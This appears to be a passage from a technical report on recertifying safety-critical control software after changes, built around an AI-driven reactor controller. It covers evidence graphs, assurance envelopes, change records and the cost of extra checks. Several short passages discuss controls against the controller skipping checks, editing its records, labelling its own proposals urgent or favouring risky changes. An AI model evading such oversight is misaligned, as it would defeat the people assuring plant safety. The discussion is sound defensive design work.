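An accepted change can invalidate older evidence. Engineers can keep a dependency graph to find which evidence is affected. The graph links each safety requirement, through the design, to the proofs and tests that support it.

Lundteigen's breakdown of a reactor trip could be the start of such a graph. Lundteigen links the requirement to trip on high pressure to a safety input module, shutdown logic in a safety controller, a safety network and an output module. These are then linked to a pressure transmitter, PT-101, on a particular input channel, and a shut-off valve, XV-101, on a particular output channel. Lundteigen credits the AI assistant Copilot with help on this breakdown, so software already drafts some of these records.

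Suppose the reactor's graph also includes the shared filter, which sits between the transmitter and the shutdown logic. Suppose also that two pieces of evidence support the requirement. One is a proof that the logic sends a close command when its input is too high. The other is a test of the time from a pressure rise at PT-101 to the closing of XV-101. When the filter changes, a program follows the links forward and marks the timing test as out of date. The proof is still valid because it concerns only the logic, so the engineers need to repeat only the test.

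If the filter is missing from the graph, the program finds nothing and both items appear valid. A tool can extract many links from code, but some exist only in the plant, such as an air supply shared by two valves. Engineers have to add these links themselves, and the controller should not be able to delete them.

### Safety cases that change in service

Evidence can also become invalid when the software has not changed. A dynamic safety case deals with this by linking its claims to measurements from the running system. For self-adaptive systems, which reconfigure themselves in service, researchers call the work of producing and renewing evidence throughout the system's life "perpetual assurance".

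Abeywickrama and colleagues propose two kinds of monitor for keeping the evidence valid. The first checks a design assumption, such as how a sensor behaves. If the assumption fails, the software reopens the claim that depends on it. The second tracks a confidence score for each claim and reopens the claim when the score falls below a threshold, for example 0.95. Such a score can look more precise than the evidence supports, so a direct measurement is better where one exists.

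The claim that a gain of 1.3 is safe for the reactor holds only while each percentage point of valve opening lowers the temperature by at least about 0.31 degrees. If deposits reduce the measured effect to 0.3 degrees, the software should reopen the claim and stop installing changes that rely on it.

The right response depends on whether the system or its surroundings have drifted. *ARC-2*, a draft proposal from the company Wybe Labs (Eide and Holt, 2026), measures compliance as the distance between a system's current state and the region that assessors certified. It would restrict or suspend a system that drifts too far. If the surroundings drift, it would repeat the certification or redefine the permitted conditions, because the old baseline no longer applies. Deposits in the reactor's cooling system are a change in the surroundings. Restoring last month's control law would not remove them,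 and that law may depend on the same outdated coolant figure.

Eide and Holt admit that nobody can measure this distance as a single number. Operators have to choose several indirect measurements and decide how often to take them, and the proposal has no trial results to guide those choices.

### A worked assurance envelope

After a change, repeating every proof and test would be wasteful, but leaving out a necessary one would be dangerous. Goswami (2026), in *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents*, treats the choice as an optimisation problem. An assurance envelope is the cheapest set of existing evidence that is sufficient to support every property a change must preserve. (The pre-authorised envelope discussed earlier is a set of permitted changes, not a set of evidence.)

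The properties are called obligations. For a new control law at the reactor, there are two:

- The temperature stays within 10 degrees of its setpoint.
- The law causes at most one demand a year on the trip.

The gate has four pieces of evidence about the new law and the current plant. The costs are hypothetical hours of rechecking.

| Evidence | What it establishes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A: proof of the new code | Commands meet the valve contract | 3 |
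| B: coolant measurements | The plant matches the equations | 1 |
| C: proof of the safety layer | The layer overrides any command that could make recovery impossible, if the equations hold | 2 |
| D: simulation of the new law | At most one demand a year on the trip | 4 |

D supports the second obligation directly. The temperature obligation has two possible supports, each of which needs two pieces of evidence:

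(A and B) or (C and B).

An AND rule applies when several pieces of evidence are necessary together. An OR rule applies when there are alternatives. To test a selection, a program starts with what the selected evidence establishes, applies every rule whose conditions are met, and repeats until it can derive nothing new. The selection is sufficient if the result includes both obligations. In symbols, the program looks for the selection *S* with the lowest cost such that

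*R* ⊆ Cn(*S*),

where *R* is the set of obligations and Cn(*S*) is everything the rules can derive from *S*.

Four pieces of evidence give 16 possible selections, and only three are sufficient. Using all four takes 10 hours, using A, B and D takes 8, and using B, C and D takes 7. The last selection is the assurance envelope.

A simpler program might record only that A, B and C each "support" the temperature obligation, and it would then choose B and D for 5 hours. But B shows only that the coolant works as expected, and working coolant does not keep the vessel cool if the controller never opens the valve.

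If the coolant measurements no longer match the equations, B is no longer available and neither route to the temperature obligation works. No selection is sufficient, so the program reports that no envelope exists. This is useful because the operator then knows that rechecking the remaining evidence cannot justify the change.

#### What the benchmark measured

Goswami compared the full method with a baseline that ignored AND rules in this way. On 249 artificial graphs, the baseline chose invalid support in 135 of 267 evaluations. It made this error in every evaluation from graph families that required several pieces of evidence together, and in no others. The error rate therefore depends on how many of these graphs Goswami included, and does not show how often real assurance tools make the mistake. The result does confirm that a list of "supporting" documents cannot replace the rules for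 combining them.

Computing time is unlikely to be a problem for the reactor. On graphs with 500 pieces of evidence, the median time was below 20 milliseconds. Three smaller graphs, with ten alternative routes to each obligation, reached the 60-second limit. The program still found valid selections for these graphs but could not prove that the selections were the cheapest.

Finding the obligations is harder. Goswami wrote them and the rules by hand, and states that automatic discovery remains unsolved. In one example, coding agents had built a version of the video game Pong, and a later requirement set a minimum of 0.5 for the horizontal share of the ball's speed. Before a repair, the share reached only 0.481, yet all 21 existing tests passed because none covered the new requirement.

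The same thing could happen with the reactor's filter. If nobody lists "the trip acts in time" as an obligation, the program may find easily obtained evidence that is sufficient to show only that the filter smooths the signal. Adding the obligation would reveal that the plant has no valid evidence for it. Goswami warns against treating an envelope as a guarantee of correctness, because it depends entirely on the obligations and rules that people supply.

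### What the prototypes automate

In 2025, Abeywickrama and colleagues automated some updates to a safety argument. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a higher one. They analysed the design with PRISM, a tool that calculates the probabilities of different outcomes in a model. When the properties they check in PRISM or the results change, their software rewrites the corresponding part of the argument.

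This keeps the argument consistent with the latest analysis, which is useful because, according to a survey the researchers cite, people still maintain most safety cases by hand, which is costly and prone to error. But the researchers linked results from their second tool, RoboChart, manually. The monitors and the handling of later changes are only proposed. Under that proposal, automation would renew low-impact claims and people would handle high-stakes ones.

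Goswami's 2026 program automates a different step, selecting evidence, and a separate routine checks that the selection is sufficient. Goswami has not tested whether coding agents make better changes when given the selected evidence. The program also assumes that each piece of evidence still applies to the current software.

An operator who combined the two would have software that chooses which evidence to recheck and updates the safety case with the results. People would still have to list the obligations, state how evidence combines, and decide whether the model resembles the plant. Because those decisions change less often than the control law, this division of work is practical for a controller with 200 proposals a year, but an error in one of them can affect hundreds of changes before anyone reviews it.

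### The record of each change

An assessor who visits after five years will find up to 1,000 proposals and no author to interview, so the records have to include the reasons for each decision. Each proposal's record needs at least six items, shown here for the rewritten control law.

| Item | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Version | A digital fingerprint of the exact program, and of the version it replaced |
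| Category | Test, with the answers to the six questions and the versions of the classifier and dependency graph |
| Reason | To reduce coolant use by 2%, marked as the controller's own statement |
| Evidence | Simulation results, the simulator's version, the coolant measurements and the assumptions behind them |
| Approver | The version of the gate, and the names of the people who authorised its rules |
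| Rollback point | The previous law with its sensor tables, and the plant conditions in which it can safely take over |

For safety software, the CASS template also requires the plant to keep master copies of released software and its documentation for as long as the software is in use. The tools that build and test the software need version control too. Without the simulator version used at the time, engineers could not repeat a three-year-old test to find out whether the control law or the simulator was at fault.

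The controller must not be able to edit these records. Eide and Holt propose a log where software can add entries but cannot remove any without leaving a trace. They keep it separate from the current assessment of the system, which people may revise. If the engineers later decide a change was in the wrong tier, they should correct its current status and leave the original entry unchanged.

The log should also include rejected proposals. Gong and colleagues explain that without them, nobody can tell whether the selection process favours risky changes. In their example, two equally likely proposals have harmful-action rates of 10% and 30%, an average of 20%. A process that always picks the second raises the risk by ten percentage points, but a log of only accepted changes would not show that a safer option existed.

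Even complete records need careful sampling. Suppose ten of the 1,000 changes were in the wrong tier. An assessor who reads 50 records at random has only about a 40% chance of finding any of them, and would need to read about 260 for a 95% chance. It is better to run a second, separately written classifier over all 1,000 records before the visit. The assessor can then read every case where the two classifiers disagree and a random sample of the rest, since both may have missed the same link.

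## What does extra rigour cost in delay and effort, and when is it worth it?

If an engineer takes two weeks, or 80 hours, to reassess one proposal, reassessing all 200 of the reactor controller's yearly proposals would take 16,000 hours. That would occupy about ten engineers full time for a year, which no plant would pay for to keep one reactor tuned. The operator has to decide which changes are worth the effort, and how long a change that makes the plant safer should wait for its checks.

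### What changes to certified software cost

Published figures are scarce, and most are estimates. The most detailed ones on everyday change work come from *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software*, which draws on interviews with 14 engineers at the SIL 2 control-system maker. It concludes that a developer there does about one impact analysis a week, each taking one or two hours, for a total of 50 to 100 hours a year.

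The individual answers vary much more than this suggests. Of the 12 answers summarised for an average analysis, two were under an hour, three were one to two hours, four were four to six hours and three were one to two days. The median is four to six hours, which would come to 200 to 300 hours a year. The engineers also found it hard to separate the analysis from working out what was wrong.

Impact analyses for the reactor's 200 proposals would take 200 to 1,200 hours a year, at one to six hours each. Software could do part of this work, but probably not the part the engineers found hardest, which was identifying the requirements, documents and indirectly affected tests. They had little trouble tracing a change through source code.

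*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) compares two projects at one company, both producing Level A software for the same aircraft. One team built autopilot modes in monthly cycles and verified each part as it went. The other built a collision-avoidance feature in the traditional sequence. The first team spent 17 hours per requirement and took 4 days on average to fix a defect, compared with 72 hours and 18 days for the second. The first team also accepted five changes to its requirements, while the second accepted none because the company discouraged late changes that would require repeating verification.

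The teams built different things, so the comparison is weak evidence for either way of working. The hours also look too low. At 17 hours each, the first team's 74 requirements add up to about 1,260 hours. Its 28 members could work that many hours in little more than a week, but the project lasted seven months.

Other figures are second-hand or cover whole systems. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of one verification tool, puts the cost of fully certifying a complex Level A avionics system at more than $25 million and the time at five years or more. Andreasyan and colleagues allow 6 to 12 months for analysing hardware failures in an emergency-braking controller, but have not checked their cost model against real projects. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites the aircraft maker Dassault as saving roughly a person-month per flight software release through formal verification, and industry surveys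 as finding savings of 30% to 50%. None of these sources gives a measured time for recertifying a single change.

### When a check is worth its delay

A check delays any benefit from a change but makes a harmful change less likely to get through. We can express both effects as an expected number of dangerous events.

Suppose a change removes a hazard rate *h*, and the check delays it by a time *T*. The delay costs *hT*. Suppose also that the check lowers the chance of a harmful update by Δ*p*, and that such an update adds a hazard rate *k* until somebody finds it after a time *D*. The check then saves Δ*pkD*, so it makes the plant safer if

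Δ*pkD* > *hT*.

Many of the controller's proposals only save coolant or energy. For these, *h* is zero, so waiting costs money but doesn't reduce safety, and the operator only has to decide whether the check is worth an engineer's time.

Suppose the change to the pressure filter would smooth the signal, preventing some needless valve movements and so cutting demands on the trip from 0.5 to 0.4 a year. Since the trip fails on 0.5% of demands, the change would prevent 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 dangerous events a year. Delaying it two weeks for reassessment would therefore add about 0.00002 expected dangerous events.

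Suppose the reassessment lowers by 10 percentage points the chance of installing a filter that makes the trip too slow to work. With such a filter, nearly all of the 0.4 demands a year would become dangerous events until the trip's annual test, on average six months later. The reassessment therefore prevents about 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02 events, roughly a thousand times as many as it adds. The 10% is a guess, but the reassessment would still be worthwhile if the true figure were 0.01%.

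### When the repair should go first

Suppose engineers find that the trip program in service mishandles noisy signals and misses one pressure rise in five. At 0.5 demands a year, this fault causes 0.1 dangerous events a year. The engineers have a correction that has passed its tests, but a full reassessment would take six weeks. They think there is a 5% chance that the correction disables the trip completely in a way that only the reassessment would reveal.

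They can install the correction and reassess it while it is in service. They can also reduce the feed until the reassessment is finished, which we assume cuts demands to a tenth. The table gives the chance of a dangerous event during the six weeks, excluding the trip's ordinary failures.

| | Normal feed | Reduced feed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the faulty program until the reassessment ends | 1 in 87 | 1 in 870 |
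| Install the correction now | 1 in 350 | 1 in 3,500 |

In this case *T* and *D* are both six weeks, so they cancel out. Installing first is safer if Δ*p* is less than *h*/*k*, which is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. Engineers could reasonably be that confident about a correction of a few lines, but perhaps not about a rewritten trip program. If they can't find an operating limit that reduces the risk enough, they should stop the reactor, although shutting down and restarting are also hazardous.

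The temporary limit needs an end date and a named person who may lift it. People should also decide which repairs are urgent, because a controller that could label its own proposals urgent could skip every slow check.

Airlines had to make an urgent repair of this kind in November 2025. On 30 October, an A320 flown by JetBlue suddenly lost altitude, and several passengers were hurt. Airbus said the incident revealed that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data (Dawn, *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident*, 2025). EASA (2026) traces the weakness to a software update in one of the onboard computers. Its emergency directive of 28 November affected around 6,000 aircraft. Airlines had to repair each aircraft before its next flight, except that they could fly it to a repair base first (Hepher, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*, 2025).

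About two-thirds of the affected aircraft were repaired by reinstalling the previous software version, which took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). That version had already been in service, so a long new review would probably have found little. The decision would have been much harder if the repair had needed new code, which is a good reason to keep the last well-tested version ready to install.

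### How the tiers set the workload

Suppose the change classifier sorts the reactor's 200 proposals as follows. The hours are hypothetical.

| Outcome | Proposals a year | Human hours each | Human hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Test | 70 | 0.5 | 35 |
| Prove | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Reassess | 4 | 80 | 320 |

The total is 415 hours, about a quarter of one engineer's year. Reassessments make up 2% of proposals but 77% of the work, so the workload depends mainly on how many proposals reach that tier.

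Proposals also have to wait for the people who assess them. Suppose one engineer does nothing but reassessments and can complete 25 in a working year of 50 weeks. If proposals arrive at random and each takes exactly two weeks, queueing theory gives an average wait, in weeks, of

ρ/(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the share of the engineer's time that the work takes up. At half capacity the wait is one week, but at 90% it is nine.

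A cautious classifier will send some proposals to Reassess unnecessarily. The next table shows the effect of misrouting a share of the 196 proposals that don't need reassessment.

| Share misrouted | Reassessments a year | Average wait | Unnecessary reassessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1 day | 0% |
| 5% | 13.8 | 9 days | 71% |
| 10% | 23.6 | 17 weeks | 83% |
| 12% | 27.5 | Grows without limit | 85% |

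During a 17-week wait, the controller makes about 65 more proposals, so the version the engineer finally examines may be long out of date. The engineer may also stop looking closely when five in six reassessments turn out to be unnecessary. At the SIL 2 manufacturer, one developer had noticed newcomers "just filling in things" to move an issue through the process.

Companies that make safety-critical products already have this problem with changes made by people. Steghöfer, Knauss and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges of Scaled Agile for Safety-Critical Systems*, held a focus group with three experts, two from carmakers and one from a medical-device company. The experts said it was hard to tell which changes needed a formal change request, so organisations raised more of them than necessary. They also said that centralised safety decisions created bottlenecks. The sample is small, but their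 account is consistent with the arithmetic.

An operator with a long queue should discard proposals rather than make the classifier less cautious. If a proposal removes no hazard, rejecting it unread loses only the expected savings. The operator could let the controller keep at most two proposals waiting for human review, so that it has to withdraw one before submitting a third. Repairs that remove a hazard should go to the front of the queue.

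### Security patches

Suppose the trip's safety controller has a flaw in the code that reads network messages, and an attacker could use it to disable the trip. Multiplying the demand rate by the trip's failure probability no longer gives the hazard rate, because the attacker could raise the pressure at the same time. The operator has to guess how often such an attack would succeed, and that rate may change overnight if somebody publishes the flaw. If the guess goes from one successful attack in 20 years to one in two years, the expected number of dangerous events during a three-month delay rises from 0.0125 to 0.125.

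Showing that a patched device is safe is harder than installing the patch quickly. *Dynamic Vulnerability Patching for Heterogeneous Embedded Systems Using Stack Frame Reconstruction* (2025) describes a system that changes running software on small devices, including medical devices and software-based industrial controllers. It fixed 102 known vulnerabilities and added at most 260 processor cycles, or about 5 microseconds at 48 MHz. By contrast, Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues (2026) say in *Patchlings* that conventional updates to cars often need months of re-validation.

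Their system, Patchlings, is designed to shorten this work by limiting what a patch can affect. Each patch lists the tasks it applies to, which are jobs the controller runs in turn, such as braking or reading messages. If two tasks use the same faulty function and the patch lists only one, the other keeps running the old code. Engineers then have fewer changes in behaviour to test, but they must make sure an attacker cannot reach the flaw through the unpatched task.

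Patchlings also reserves time for future patches. Suppose engineers add 10 microseconds to every cycle of a task when they first analyse its timing. The processor idles during this time until a patch needs it. If a patch takes at most 4 microseconds, the processor idles for the rest, and the task's time limit stays the same. The engineers don't have to repeat the timing analysis for the whole system, as long as their worst-case times are correct and the patches never use more than the reserve.

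Liu and colleagues tested this on an automotive development board. They patched a low-priority task while a simulated braking task ran, and the braking task never missed its 500-microsecond deadline. Writing the patch blocked the board's memory for less than 70 microseconds at a time. Erasing the memory, as conventional updates do, would have blocked it for about 5,900 microseconds. They also fixed seven known vulnerabilities in two operating systems.

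These results concern speed and timing. The researchers did not measure how much re-validation time Patchlings saves, and the system has no safety certification. Engineers also cannot fully withdraw a patch. They can replace it with an empty one, but this does not undo changes the original patch made to stored data, which is a serious limitation for a plant that relies on rollback.

If the reactor's trip uses its network connection only to report its status, the operator should first disconnect it from the network. An engineer would then have to read the status at the equipment, but the patch could go through the usual checks without leaving the trip open to attack over the network. If the trip needs the connection, the operator can compare *h* and *k* as before and may decide to install the patch before running those checks, with the feed reduced.

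A proof may also be quicker for a security patch than for most new code. Six of the seven vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues fixed were arithmetic or memory errors, such as failing to check the length of a message. For such errors, the property that the patch must restore is short and easy to state.

### Three ways to save effort

#### Batching

An operator can assess several changes as a batch. Early in a project, the SIL 2 manufacturer's engineers package new development into one item and write a single comprehensive impact analysis. Batching also lets assessors examine combined effects, such as the total delay from the slower filter and the two-reading rule.

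The first change in a batch has to wait for the last. At one proposal every 44 hours, that wait is more than 16 days for a batch of ten, so a repair that removes a hazard should never be held for a batch. Larger batches are also more likely to contain an unsafe change. If 5% of proposals are unsafe, a batch of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one. The assessors must then either reject all ten or work out which are unsafe.

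#### Narrower interfaces

Engineers have less to re-examine when a change can affect fewer things. Giving the reactor's trip a separate transmitter limits what a change can affect, and software can have similar boundaries. Steghöfer and colleagues suggest dividing the safety case into modules, so a team can update its own part and reassess only what a change affects.

The plant has to pay for the extra equipment, and the software's designers have less freedom because the controller can no longer use every signal or share every component. Somebody also has to show that the boundary holds. The focus group's companies did not use the published methods for modular safety cases. Steghöfer and colleagues think this is because those methods depend on a particular architecture or notation.

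Even with clear boundaries, the savings vary. Goswami measured how much existing evidence a program could leave out by selecting only what a change needed. In artificial examples, the typical saving, measured in pieces of evidence rather than hours of work, ranged from none to 80%, depending on how the evidence fitted together.

#### Proving an envelope once

If a pre-authorised envelope for the filter takes 200 hours to prove and each separate reassessment takes 80, the envelope saves effort overall from the third change onward. It saves the most when the controller makes many similar changes.

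In return, the plant loses any improvement outside the range, and it may have to hold some capacity in reserve. Patchlings reserves processor time. The filter's envelope reserves enough of the vessel's pressure margin to cover the longest permitted delay, even while the actual delay is shorter. The operator may therefore have to run the reactor at a slightly lower pressure all year so that those later changes take little time and effort.
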